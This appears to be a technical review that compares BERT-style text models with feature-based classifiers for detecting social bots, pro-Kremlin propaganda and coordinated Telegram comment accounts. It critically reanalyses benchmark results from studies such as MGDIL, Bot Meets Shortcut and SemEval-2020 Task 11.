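Wang and colleagues trained TRACE-Bot on part of the fox8 botnet and tested it on the rest. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*. They trained detectors on 13 Twitter datasets from 2015 to 2019 and tested them on two later ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. AdaBoost, a feature-based classifier that used only profile data, had a macro-F1 of 0.685 on TwiBot-20 and 0.267 on Fox8-23. A neural network that also used RoBERTa's vectors for the posts scored lower than AdaBoost on TwiBot-20 (0.607) but much higher on Fox8-23 (0.533).

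Neither detector was useful on Fox8-23, where AdaBoost classified almost every account as human and the RoBERTa network classified almost every account as a bot. The researchers' own system, MGDIL, reached 0.767 and 0.941. But it uses a much larger language model than RoBERTa, was trained on more accounts and took summaries as input instead of posts, so its results are poor evidence about BERT-style models.

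### Which accounts came with posts

Qiao and colleagues removed duplicate accounts and surplus bots, which left 58,958 training accounts, half of them bots.

| Training dataset | Humans | Bots | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci 2015 | 1,950 | 3,351 | yes |
| Cresci 2017 | 3,471 | 5,910 | yes |
| Gilani 2017 | 1,249 | 307 | no |
| Stock 2018 | 6,171 | 2,027 | no |
| Midterm 2018 | 8,056 | 12,115 | no |
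| Celebrities 2019 | 5,901 | 0 | no |
| Verified accounts 2019 | 1,960 | 0 | no |
| Pornographic bots 2019 | 0 | 5,104 | no |
| Five smaller 2019 datasets | 720 | 666 | no |

The profile-only detectors could learn from all 13 datasets. The RoBERTa network could use only the two Cresci collections, which hold a quarter of the accounts, and graph-based detectors could use only Cresci 2015, the one training dataset with follow links. AdaBoost therefore had more varied training data than RoBERTa, whose data came from a few old spam campaigns, so any difference in their results may not be due to the models alone.

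The posts may be even more lopsided than the table suggests. Qiao and colleagues say that Cresci 2017 has no posts by its human accounts, although the original collection included them. If their copy lacked these posts, 83% of the training accounts with posts were bots, compared with 42% of those without posts.

The two test datasets, TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23, both include posts from bots and humans. After duplicates were removed, TwiBot-20 had 4,754 humans and 6,569 bots, while Fox8-23 still had all 1,140 bots but only 285 humans. Yang and Menczer had drawn Fox8-23's humans equally from four older datasets, three of which are in the training data here. The 855 missing humans are exactly the number drawn from those three, so the remaining 285 probably all come from the fourth, an annotated collection by Varol and colleagues.

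### Opposite mistakes on Fox8-23

Qiao and colleagues ran each detector with five random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The table gives the mean macro-F1 and the standard deviation across the runs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small, ordinary neural network.

| Detector | Evidence | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | profile | 0.685 ± 0.001 | 0.267 ± 0.006 |
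| MLP | profile | 0.703 ± 0.029 | 0.524 ± 0.219 |
| MLP with RoBERTa | profile and posts | 0.607 ± 0.099 | 0.533 ± 0.073 |
| BotRGCN | profile, posts and follow links | 0.561 ± 0.106 | not tested |
| MGDIL | profile and summary of posts | 0.767 ± 0.003 | 0.941 ± 0.008 |

AdaBoost's lead over the RoBERTa network on TwiBot-20 is weak evidence for the reversal because it is smaller than the network's variation between runs. The network's lead on Fox8-23 is much larger than the variation between runs. But the MLP without RoBERTa did almost as well there on average, and its results varied so much that the comparison can't show whether the posts helped.

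Bots make up 80% of the Fox8-23 accounts, so labelling every account a bot would give an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.444. The RoBERTa network's accuracy was 82.2%, which together with its macro-F1 implies that it caught nearly all the bots but recognised only about one in ten of the humans. AdaBoost's accuracy was 27.5%, and its scores imply that it recognised nearly all the humans but caught only about one in ten of the bots.

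Qiao and colleagues attribute the poor results to large differences between datasets, which detectors handle badly when they rely on patterns specific to their training data. They don't discuss why the two detectors failed in opposite directions, so what follows is an inference from the data.

Account features probably transferred to TwiBot-20 because of Twitter's verification mark. The training data includes datasets of verified humans and of celebrities, and TwiBot-20 labels verified accounts as human. That rule doesn't help detect the bots in fox8. They followed 140 accounts and had posted 150 tweets on average, and most had a profile description. A classifier trained to detect purchased followers or pornographic spam would find little to flag in these accounts, and Botometer had failed on them in the same way.

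The RoBERTa network may have learned the opposite bias from the Cresci data. If most of its training accounts with posts were bots, having posts could count as evidence of automation, and every account in Fox8-23 has posts. Language is another possible reason, since some of the humans in Cresci 2015 came from an Italian election hashtag. Testing the network on accounts with their posts removed would help separate these explanations.

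The threshold could also explain some of the failure. A detector may rank bots above humans fairly well and still put nearly all of both groups on the same side of 0.5. AUC would have shown this, but the main results include only accuracy and macro-F1.

### How topic and mood mislead a text model

A separate experiment shows how easily text models learn patterns that don't hold for other accounts. In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on frozen RoBERTa vectors from five tweets per user. They chose the training accounts so that a superficial trait matched the label; for example, all the bots might be cheerful and all the humans gloomy. They then tested the classifier on accounts where the trait was unrelated to the label, and on accounts where the link was reversed.

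The table shows accuracy for two of the paper's twelve combinations of trait and dataset. The last row gives the results after one of its remedies was applied.

| Training accounts | TwiBot-20, topic: no link | TwiBot-20, topic: reversed | Cresci 2017, sentiment: no link | Cresci 2017, sentiment: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link between trait and label | 0.684 | 0.663 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Trait matches label | 0.535 | 0.164 | 0.625 | 0.287 |
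| Trait matches label, with remedy | 0.635 | 0.522 | 0.836 | 0.690 |

An accuracy of 0.164 is far below chance, so the classifier had learned to judge accounts by topic and was usually wrong once the topics were swapped. Accuracy fell much less on Cresci 2015, from 0.985 to 0.941 when the topics were reversed. Perhaps those bots differ from the humans in so many other ways that the classifier didn't need the topic. The reversed test is an artificial worst case, and the test with no link is closer to what a detector might encounter. In that test, the average relative loss over all twelve combinations was 17%.

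The remedy starts with an LLM, which rewrites tweets to change the trait while keeping their meaning and whatever distinguishes bots from people. Zheng and colleagues used the rewritten tweets in three ways. They balanced the tweets of each user, balanced the two classes across the dataset, or trained RoBERTa to give similar vectors to the original and rewritten versions. The third method, shown in the last row of the table, usually helped most on TwiBot-20 and Cresci 2017 but made some results on Cresci 2015 slightly worse. All three methods require someone to know in advance which trait is misleading. It is also unclear whether an LLM can preserve the signs of a bot when researchers struggle to define them.

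Adding the follow graph did little to reduce the performance loss, probably because the graph-based models start from the same RoBERTa vectors as the text-based ones. The average loss was 30% for graph-based models and 33% for text-based ones.

### Turning accounts into short descriptions

MGDIL's first two steps give accounts from different datasets the same format.

1. **The profile becomes text.** A program writes out up to 39 profile fields, such as "followers_count = 705", along with the account's own description. Missing fields can simply be left out. One example in the paper is an Italian account that introduces itself as the only dog cool enough to be on Twitter.
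2. **An LLM summarises the posts.** DeepSeek-V3.2 reads an account's posts and completes a fixed sentence about their themes, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. For each of the five, it picks one to three labels from a short list, such as "Casual" or "SelfPromotion".

The LLM summarizes each account with at most 15 labels from a set of 28. These summaries are much closer to hand-chosen text features than to what RoBERTa extracts from posts, because the researchers chose the categories and the LLM replaces the hand-written rules that an older system would use to assign them.

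Three of the five categories cover topic, sentiment and emotion, which Zheng and colleagues treat as shortcuts. Qiao and colleagues' own analysis shows that relying on these traits is risky. In Cresci 2015, bots were more positive than humans and wrote more about entertainment and lifestyle. In Fox8-23, bots were more negative and wrote about cryptocurrency, politics and technology, while humans wrote more about entertainment and lifestyle. A detector that relied on the 2015 pattern would mistake the newer bots for humans and the newer humans for bots.

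### Removing traces of the source

The next steps are meant to stop the detector from relying on such patterns. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a text-generating model with 1.5 billion weights, reads the profile and summary and turns them into a vector. The researchers trained it with LoRA, as Trokhymovych and colleagues had trained Gemma. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_cls + 0.2·L_adv + 0.2·L_con

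L_cls is the usual cross-entropy loss for telling bots from humans.

L_adv, the adversarial term, comes from a second classifier that predicts from the vector whether the account's dataset dates from 2015 to 2017, from 2018 or from 2019. Backpropagation trains this classifier normally but flips the sign of the gradient when it reaches the language model, so the language model's weights change in the direction that makes the period harder to identify. For example, if the vectors of 2018 accounts all contain some trace of the US midterm elections, this training should weaken it.

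L_con, the contrastive part, pulls together the vectors of accounts in the same class from different periods and pushes bots and humans apart. A fake follower bought in 2013 should end up near a political bot from 2018, and both far from the celebrities.

*EAGLE* (2024) had already combined an adversarial and a contrastive loss when fine-tuning RoBERTa to detect AI-generated text, with text generators in place of time periods. Its contrastive loss has a slightly different purpose, which is to keep the vectors stable under small changes in wording.

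Qiao and colleagues grouped the datasets by period because many were too small to treat separately. Grouping also makes sense because six of the 13 datasets contain only bots or only humans, so removing all information about the dataset from a vector would also remove much of the information about the label. However, the adversarial loss doesn't remove differences between datasets from the same period. A model can still learn to recognise the celebrity dataset, where everyone is human, and the pornographic bots, since both date from 2019.

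### Which parts helped

The researchers removed parts of the system in turn. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Version | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA fine-tuning, profile only | 0.737 ± 0.033 | 0.349 ± 0.162 |
| Plain LoRA fine-tuning, profile and summary | 0.730 ± 0.020 | 0.704 ± 0.172 |
| MGDIL without either extra loss | 0.744 ± 0.019 | 0.894 ± 0.030 |
| MGDIL without the adversarial loss | 0.757 ± 0.015 | 0.915 ± 0.028 |
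| MGDIL without the contrastive loss | 0.764 ± 0.004 | 0.936 ± 0.023 |
| MGDIL, profile only | 0.768 ± 0.001 | 0.873 ± 0.033 |
| MGDIL, complete | 0.767 ± 0.003 | 0.941 ± 0.008 |

The two extra losses together add 0.023 on TwiBot-20 and 0.047 on Fox8-23, and most of the gain comes from the adversarial loss. They also make results vary much less between training runs. This consistency may matter more than the higher average, because someone deploying a detector trains it once and can't know whether that run was a lucky one.

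The paper describes the second and third rows as the same fine-tuned model with the same input and neither extra loss, yet their scores differ by 0.190 on Fox8-23. Plain fine-tuning varied so much that chance could explain part of this gap. Another possible cause is that the plain version learned to write its answer as a word, while MGDIL classifies the vector. Either way, most of MGDIL's 0.237 lead over plain fine-tuning on Fox8-23 doesn't come from the extra losses, which the paper presents as the remedy.

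The profile-only version's score of 0.873 on Fox8-23 is just as surprising, because AdaBoost scored only 0.267 there with profile data. The profiles therefore did contain usable evidence. Some of it likely came from the descriptions, where many fox8 bots mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchain. A language model can use those words, whereas AdaBoost probably received only numbers and yes-or-no fields.

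Adding the summary to the profile made no difference on TwiBot-20 but raised the score by 0.068 on Fox8-23. Raw posts helped less than summaries, and the detector sometimes did worse with them than with the profile alone. Qiao and colleagues suggest that long posting histories are too noisy and repetitive. But the model accepts at most 2,048 tokens, enough for only about 50 tweets, so it may have received only a small part of each history. Also, the only raw posts it was trained on came from the Cresci data, where the wording identifies the campaign, and a summary hides most of that wording.

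The researchers also fed MGDIL's vectors into two graph-based detectors. BotRGCN's macro-F1 on TwiBot-20 rose from 0.561 to 0.751, and RGT's from 0.591 to 0.767. MGDIL alone had scored 0.767 without using any follow links, so neither graph-based detector improved on it.

Prompting an LLM without training worked poorly, as it had for Veit and Lones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.385 on TwiBot-20 because it labeled nearly every account a bot. The same model wrote the summaries, so its descriptions could apparently help another classifier even though it could not classify the accounts itself.

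### How far the result carries

MGDIL classified 79.8% of the TwiBot-20 accounts correctly. Hays and colleagues' decision tree reached 82% using only whether an account was verified, which was also part of MGDIL's input. The tree had the advantage of training on TwiBot-20, but the comparison shows how much accuracy a detector can lose by training on other datasets.

Fox8-23 contains one botnet and a few hundred people whose tweets are years older, so the high score there could depend on something peculiar to that pairing. Two targets are also too few to tell which result is more typical. Qiao and colleagues also list an earlier method, AdaBot, with a macro-F1 of 0.742 and an accuracy of 64.4% on TwiBot-20. With two classes, macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy, so the 0.742 must be some other score, and MGDIL's lead over AdaBot is unknown.

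The study did not include a BERT-style model fine-tuned on the same profiles and summaries. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 14 times as many weights as the smaller BERT and was trained on four times as many accounts as the RoBERTa network. RoBERTa might do nearly as well with the same input. It might also do much worse, since plain fine-tuning did not make Qwen reliable even with its size and good input.

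The test datasets were not completely unseen either. The researchers set aside 20% of the test data for validation and kept the version of each model that was most accurate on that portion. *DEER* (2025) describes domain generalization as training without any data from the target. MGDIL's training fits that description, but the selection of its final model does not, because it used target data.

### A few labels from the new source

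Using labels from the new source openly may be more practical. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa that detects machine-written text, though not in tweets. They used MAGE, a collection that covers ten kinds of writing and 27 generators. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, RoBERTa caught 80.1% of machine-written texts when trained on all ten kinds, but an average of 58.8% when the tested kind was left out of training.

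AUC fell much less, from 0.982 to 0.934, so it doesn't reflect most of the problem. On kinds of writing it hadn't trained on, RoBERTa still tended to rank machine-written texts above human ones. But it gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so an ordinary threshold would have flagged most of them. The RoBERTa network on Fox8-23 made the same kind of mistake. Adding more training datasets helped Shen and colleagues somewhat, but a large gap remained.

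Their remedy needs 20 labelled texts from the new source, ten human and ten machine-written. They first trained small LoRA matrices on the known kinds of writing so that a few further steps would adapt them to a new kind. Adaptation raised the share of machine texts caught from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the adapted and original models raised it to 69.0%:

p = w·p_original + (1 − w)·p_adapted, with w = 2·|p_original − 0.5|

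The original model's predictions were nearly certain for 99.4% of the texts, so its weight, w, was almost always at least 0.9. The adapted model therefore changed individual scores only slightly. It mainly reordered texts that the original model had scored almost alike, which is enough to affect the results when the threshold allows only 1% false alarms.

In a related test, results were almost the same with anywhere from 5 to 50 examples per class, so the labelling itself would take little work. The difficulty with bots is knowing the right labels. A researcher can ask an LLM for ten machine-written reviews, but has no comparable way to get ten confirmed accounts from an undiscovered botnet.

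## Pro-Kremlin news articles and Telegram channels in several languages

Labeling propaganda takes much less work than labeling bots if researchers give every article its outlet's label. In *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts*, Solopova, Popescu and colleagues (2023) did this with 18,229 articles from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A classifier using multilingual BERT's vectors reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for an SVM using hand-chosen text features. On posts from Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, the SVM did better, with an F1 of 0.64 compared with 0.58 for BERT.

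Both models used only the text, so BERT's lead on news articles comes from the method. But BERT's weights stayed frozen, so the comparison doesn't test fine-tuning. A bigger problem is that most of the pro-Kremlin articles were in Russian and hardly any of the others were, so a model could do fairly well just by recognising the language.

### Labels by outlet

Solopova and colleagues collected articles at eight points between 23 February and 4 April 2022. They counted Ukrainian outlets as pro-Kremlin if journalists had caught them copying Russian news, and Romanian ones if a browser extension listed them as fake news sites. The pro-Western outlets included Ukrainska Pravda, the BBC and Le Monde. Nobody checked individual articles, so a routine market report from the Russian news agency Interfax would count as pro-Kremlin.

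Sorting the articles by language shows how uneven the collection is. (The table assumes that the pro-Western Ukrainian outlets published only in Ukrainian, as the paper's list of sources implies.)

| Language of the article | Pro-Western outlets | Pro-Kremlin outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 7 | 5,753 |
| Ukrainian | 3,298 | 474 |
| Romanian | 4,049 | 3,007 |
| English | 1,060 | 0 |
| French | 458 | 123 |

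The first experiment left French out of the training data. On the other four languages, a rule that labels every Russian article pro-Kremlin and every other article pro-Western would be correct 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

### Results on news articles

The SVM's 41 linguistic features include average sentence length, passive verbs, negations, words for eight emotions, and clauses of reason ("because") or concession ("although"). The researchers also added 116 keywords, mostly from a glossary by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council that lists recommended terms alongside their Russian counterparts. The keywords didn't improve the results on news articles.

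The other model is a linear classifier trained on multilingual BERT vectors, one for each article. BERT has a length limit, so this model probably used only part of each long article, whereas the SVM's features cover the whole text.

| Model | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on text features | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression on text features | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Small neural network on text features | 0.80 | 0.64 |
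| SVM on text features | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Linear classifier on BERT vectors | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The language rule, which uses no information about propaganda, has a kappa of 0.61. That is higher than logistic regression's and close to the neural network's. Only the SVM and BERT clearly did better than the rule.

The paper's text and results table give different error counts for the SVM on the 1,768 test articles. The text reports 108 false alarms and 120 missed pro-Kremlin articles, while the table reports 156 and 151. The text is probably right, because its counts imply an accuracy of 87%, in line with the F1 of 0.87, while the table's imply only 83%. BERT raised 97 false alarms, nearly as many as the SVM's 108, but missed only 42 pro-Kremlin articles, about a third of the SVM's 120. The paper describes the scores both as averages over five models and as the best of the five, so it's unclear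 which they are.

Both models made disproportionately many mistakes on Romanian articles. Solopova and colleagues suggest that the SVM had trouble with features of the language itself, such as frequent comparatives. A simpler explanation, which also covers BERT, is that Romanian was the only language with thousands of training articles on each side, so it was the only one that gave little clue to an article's label.

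### A language missing from the training data

The researchers also tested both models on French articles. According to the text, there were 40, half from each side, and both models did about as well as guessing. BERT labelled 39 of the 40 as pro-Kremlin, for an F1 of 0.52. The SVM made more errors in the opposite direction, missing 14 of the 20 pro-Kremlin articles and wrongly flagging six of the others, for an F1 of 0.50.

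The table lists 22 SVM mistakes on only 20 French texts, which is impossible. Even 40 articles are too few to show which model performs better on French. Still, the result suggests that multilingual vectors aren't enough for a classifier to work in a new language, at least when the training labels correlate so closely with language.

Adding French articles to the training data raised the overall F1 to 0.884 for the SVM and 0.93 for BERT. The paper's text describes this as a gain of 0.08, but its table shows a gain of about 0.01. Only 3% of the articles are in French, and the paper gives no separate score for them, so it is unclear whether the models learned to classify them.

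### From news to Telegram

The same two models, trained only on news, then classified 14,525 Telegram posts from Ukrainian channels such as Operativni ZSU and Russian ones such as Rybar. The posts were 10 to 20 times shorter than the news articles. The total is almost exactly twice the number of posts from Ukrainian channels, and the reported kappas fit an even split, so the researchers seem to have used equal numbers from each side.

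On that assumption, the error counts give these rates:

| | SVM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Kremlin posts missed | 3,402 (47%) | 212 (3%) |
| Ukrainian posts wrongly flagged | 2,013 (28%) | 5,770 (79%) |
| Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| F1 for pro-Kremlin posts | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

BERT wrongly flagged only about 12% of the pro-Western news articles, but on Telegram it flagged four out of five Ukrainian posts, which would make it useless for moderation. The SVM's error rates both rose on Telegram, where it missed nearly half the pro-Kremlin posts and flagged more than a quarter of the Ukrainian ones.

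The SVM's lead also depends on the choice of score. The paper's F1 scores, 0.58 for BERT and 0.64 for the SVM (0.62 in the text), are close to accuracy. BERT leads by 0.11 when F1 is calculated for pro-Kremlin posts alone, but the SVM leads by 0.10 when both classes are weighted equally. Neither model is good enough for the ranking to matter much in practice.

Language could explain part of BERT's bias. Only seven of the 5,760 Russian articles in the training data came from a pro-Western outlet, so BERT may have learned to treat Russian as a sign of Kremlin propaganda. It would then flag posts from Ukrainian channels, which are often in Russian. The paper counts 1,568 Ukrainian-channel posts in each language but 7,263 in total, so the real proportion in Russian is unclear. BERT also flagged nearly every French article by pro-Ukrainian outlets, which suggests that it tends more generally to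 call unfamiliar text pro-Kremlin. A different threshold might have corrected some of these errors, and some of those made by the RoBERTa network that labelled nearly every Fox8-23 account a bot.

The SVM's difficulty may have more to do with text length. It divides each count by the number of words, so one "because" in a 20-word post weighs as much as 20 in a 400-word article. Most short posts contain none of the clauses the SVM relied on. The keywords raised its F1 slightly here, from 0.61 to 0.62.

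### Adding Telegram to the training data

When the researchers trained both models on news and Telegram posts together, BERT again scored higher than the SVM, with an F1 of 0.92 in the paper's table, or 0.90 in its text, against 0.88. F1 is a poor guide here because 61,595 of the Telegram posts came from Russian channels, making about 81% of the combined collection pro-Kremlin. A model that labeled everything pro-Kremlin would therefore be about 81% accurate.

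Kappa corrects for this and shows a wider gap, 0.81 for BERT and 0.66 for the SVM. If the test set had the same proportions as the whole collection, the SVM wrongly flagged about 44% of the texts from pro-Western and Ukrainian sources, and BERT about 8%. (BERT's error counts imply an even higher kappa, of about 0.89, so its scores and counts don't quite match.)

This was another in-domain test. All the Telegram posts came from eight channels, three of them Russian. The paper does not indicate that the researchers kept any channel out of the training data, so BERT may simply have learned to recognise the channels.

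### What the SVM learned

Solopova and colleagues concede that BERT might have "learnt the style of the media outlets" instead of propaganda. They are more confident that the SVM captures the Kremlin's manipulative vocabulary, and they argue that its transparency can make up for a slightly lower score.

The same doubt applies to the SVM, because it was trained on the same labels. It reached 0.87 on news without using any keywords, so that score can't depend on the Kremlin's vocabulary. Its features could reflect the language or the outlet's house style just as easily as a political message.

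To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how far F1 fell. Clauses of reason and passive verbs pointed to pro-Western outlets, while words such as "however" and clauses of concession pointed to pro-Kremlin ones. The researchers remark that the pro-Kremlin features could pass for neutral journalism out of context.

Some of the keywords are more convincing. "Special operation", the Kremlin's term for the war, is a political choice of words, and so is writing "on Ukraine" instead of "in Ukraine", which treats the country as a territory. But an outlet can apply such conventions to every article, including a football report. The analysis shows which words the SVM used, which is a real advantage over BERT, but it can't show that those words identify propaganda within an outlet. (The paper also describes the analysed SVM as linear,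 while its appendix gives a more complex, non-linear SVM as the best one. The explanation may therefore be of a different model from the one that scored 0.87.)

A better test would keep whole outlets out of the training data. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests, run after an ordinary one gave suspiciously good results. The data were 3,219 English articles from propaganda sites that appeared after the invasion and 1,004 articles about the war from established newspapers. On the ordinary test, a fine-tuned RoBERTa classified 99.7% of articles correctly, and a classifier using only word weights reached 98.5%. Fine-tuning added only 1.2 points because counting words was almost enough to distinguish the two groups of outlets.

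Faye and colleagues took these scores as a warning that the models might fail on new sources. They then split the articles in different ways, including by outlet, and added information about genre, topic and persuasion techniques to fastText word embeddings. The resulting classifier outperformed an equivalent one that used only the embeddings. This supports the idea that hand-chosen categories can make a detector more robust, but the improvement was over fastText, not RoBERTa.

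Hand-chosen features don't necessarily prevent this problem. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written Russian text and found that a model using only each document's source ranked documents better than 22 style features did. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, the source-only model typically labelled every human document from a new source as machine-written. BERT made much the same mistake with the French articles.

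### Topic and style as shortcuts

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a shortcut test similar to Zheng and colleagues' on misinformation detectors, including two that use frozen BERT-style vectors. In such a test, false stories might be mostly negative in tone in the training data and mostly positive in the test data. Misinformation is a related but different category from propaganda, which can be true.

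For DeBERTa, average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 82% to 73% when the misleading trait was topic, and by about the same amount when it was style. The effect varied widely by dataset. Reversing the topics lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 35.1% on one dataset and had no effect on two others. Accuracy rose on a few, perhaps because some of the test sets appear to be very small.

Accuracy fell much further when an LLM rewrote the texts to create the shortcut. When the shortcut was a formal or informal tone, BERT's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 8.8%, evidently because it had learned to classify texts almost entirely by tone. Having an LLM paraphrase the texts before training and testing raised accuracy to 58.6%.

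Two LLMs classified the stories from a prompt, without training on them. Their accuracy hardly changed, because they could not learn the shortcut, but it was only 54% and 59% to begin with.

None of the seven detectors in these experiments used mainly hand-chosen features, so the results don't show whether the SVM would be safer. It might well not be, because many of its features measure tone and style directly, and a reversal of style could mislead it at least as badly. Apart from the keywords, its features don't measure topic directly, and this may protect it somewhat when the subject of the news changes.

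### Labels for passages

Annotators can avoid the problem of outlet labels by marking the propaganda within each article. For *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) had six professional annotators do this for 536 English news articles. Two annotators marked each article separately, then settled doubtful cases with a third person. In total, the annotators marked 8,981 passages and assigned each to one of 14 techniques, such as loaded language, flag-waving or appeals to fear.

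The training and test articles came from the same outlets, 13 with a reputation for propaganda and 36 without one. But recognising the outlet helps a model much less here, because the model still has to find the right words within the article.

The contest had two parts, finding the passages and naming the technique in a given passage. Finding earned partial credit for overlap, so its F1 isn't comparable with the scores for whole articles. These are corrected results for some of the entries:

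| Part | Team | Method | Rank | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Hitachi | several transformers combined with LSTMs | 1 of 35 | 0.517 |
| Finding | UTMN | logistic regression | 23 | 0.377 |
| Finding | UAIC1860 | random forest | 28 | 0.327 |
| Naming | ApplicaAI | RoBERTa models with extra training data | 1 of 31 | 0.637 |
| Naming | JUST | fine-tuned BERT | 15 | 0.554 |
| Naming | UAIC1860 | random forest | 26 | 0.412 |
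| Naming | UNTLing | logistic regression | 27 | 0.391 |

Pretraining explains only part of the winners' lead, since they also combined many models and, in ApplicaAI's case, labelled extra text automatically. The plain fine-tuned BERT is a fairer comparison, and it beat the best feature-based entry at naming techniques by 0.14, a much larger gain than BERT's 0.05 over the SVM on Solopova's articles. A word list may recognise loaded language, but it is less able to detect a technique such as causal oversimplification, which depends on how the parts of a sentence relate to each other.

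Transformers didn't always do better, however. One team's fine-tuned BERT scored 0.344 at finding passages, below UTMN's logistic regression. In *UTMN at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Mikhalkova, Ganzherli and colleagues (2020) explain that they wanted a system that used little enough computation to test many ideas quickly. The logistic regression trained and classified the test data in under two and a half minutes, while BERT needed about 40 minutes for one pass through the training data. Of the 843 numbers the logistic regression used for each word, 800 came from word embeddings, so its features weren't purely hand-made.

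Many of the best entries used hand-chosen features alongside a transformer. One team counted how often a phrase appeared in the whole article, because BERT had trouble detecting repetition across long distances. In the PAN contest, repetition across tweets was likewise easier to detect by counting.

Early LLMs didn't make trained models obsolete for this task. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus on six propaganda techniques, but those two didn't beat an older trained model. All three LLMs are now far behind current ones.

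### Propaganda outside propaganda outlets

Outlet labels also miss pro-Kremlin claims in mainstream media. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, had people read 2,183 search results in nine languages and judge whether each supported a particular Russian narrative, such as the claim that sanctions mainly harm Europe. They found support in 388 documents. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of these because many came from outlets not on any such list.

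In a study by Tonneau and colleagues, three trained classifiers, including XLM-RoBERTa and a logistic regression on frozen embeddings, reached an F1 of about 0.5 on the supporting documents. The best of four prompted LLMs reached 0.73. The study had no baseline with hand-chosen features, so its results don't show whether BERT-style models outperform feature-based classifiers on this task.

The smaller LLMs often mistook documents that only discussed a narrative for ones that endorsed it. The human annotators had the same difficulty. When two of them disagreed, a third decided in 62% of cases that the document did not support the narrative.

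## Accounts that spread propaganda in Telegram comments

Solopova and colleagues tested Telegram posts written by channel owners, but propaganda also appears in the comments under these posts, from accounts that pose as ordinary readers. Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram*, found 6,250 of these accounts in Russian-language channels. Their best detector, a small neural network that takes frozen BERT-style vectors as input, classified 97.4% of messages correctly, compared with 83.8% for a classifier with eight hand-chosen features.

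None of the eight features records which words a message contains, so the gap doesn't show that the vectors would beat a good word-based classifier. The accounts were also easier to recognise because they often reused their texts. On a second propaganda network, a detector that used only the text of the reply scored less than one point higher than one that used the features.

### Finding the accounts

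In July 2023 the researchers noticed comments from accounts that posted only replies, usually to messages that mentioned subjects such as Putin, Zelensky or feminism. Their usernames were either meaningless strings like "fymopexiruf" or Western names. Their replies ignored what the other person had said and lacked the "I agree" or "but" that people tend to begin with.

Kireev and colleagues collected 17.3 million messages from 13 channels, 12 of which they had chosen because they had seen such accounts there. For 11 channels they also saved messages as they arrived, from 16 August to 16 October 2023, because Telegram's export leaves out anything that moderators have deleted. They then identified the accounts in four steps:

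1. Two of the researchers read the messages of every active account in one lightly moderated channel. They labelled an account as propaganda only if both its username and its unconnected replies fitted the pattern.
2. They listed every text of more than 30 characters that these accounts had posted. Ordinary users very rarely repeat texts that long.
3. They searched all the channels for other accounts that had posted any of the same texts, checked each match by hand, and added the new accounts' texts to the list.
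4. They repeated the search until it found no more accounts.

The search found 78,370 messages from the 6,250 accounts, or 1.8% of the messages saved in real time. It reached the same total when the researchers started from only 5% of their hand-labelled accounts, so the network is tightly linked.

The two labellers agreed with a kappa of about 0.96. The version that Kireev and colleagues posted in June 2024 instead reported roughly 90% agreement on which accounts spread propaganda. This agreement shows that the labellers applied the same rules, but not that the rules catch every propaganda account. The search would miss an account that wrote a new text each time, and that account would count as an ordinary user in both training and testing.

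### Coordination without proof of automation

Kireev and colleagues avoid calling the accounts bots because they could not confirm that software ran them. The evidence that the accounts were coordinated is much stronger. In the hand-labelled sample, a propaganda account had texts in common with about 12 others on average, while 93% of ordinary users had none in common with anyone. The same texts also appeared in different channels. The researchers conclude that a single organisation probably ran the network, but they don't name it.

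More than half of the propaganda accounts were active for less than a day, and many sent over ten messages in that time. Most ordinary users stayed active for more than five days and sent fewer than ten messages in total. Readers apparently didn't notice the difference, since propaganda messages drew an average of 0.42 replies and ordinary ones 0.43.

These habits would make good account features, but the detectors don't use them. Telegram has no profile pages, and a moderator can't see an account's contacts or its activity in other channels. Names are easy to hide or change. About 28% of ordinary users hid their usernames, and one of the network's two naming patterns disappeared midway through the study. A moderator could still see how long an account had been active in their own channel, so the study could have included a baseline with a few account features. Without one, it can't show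 whether text is better evidence than behaviour.

### Reading the reply together with its trigger

Kireev and colleagues call the message that a propaganda account replies to its trigger. Their best detector works on the pair:

1. A Russian version of Sentence-BERT, a BERT model trained further so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, turns the trigger into a vector t and the reply into a vector r. Its weights stay frozen.
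2. The detector joins the two vectors end to end.
3. A three-layer neural network f, trained on labelled pairs, computes the score p = f([t; r]).

The researchers also trained one detector on r alone and another on t alone, and combined the outputs of those two in an ensemble.

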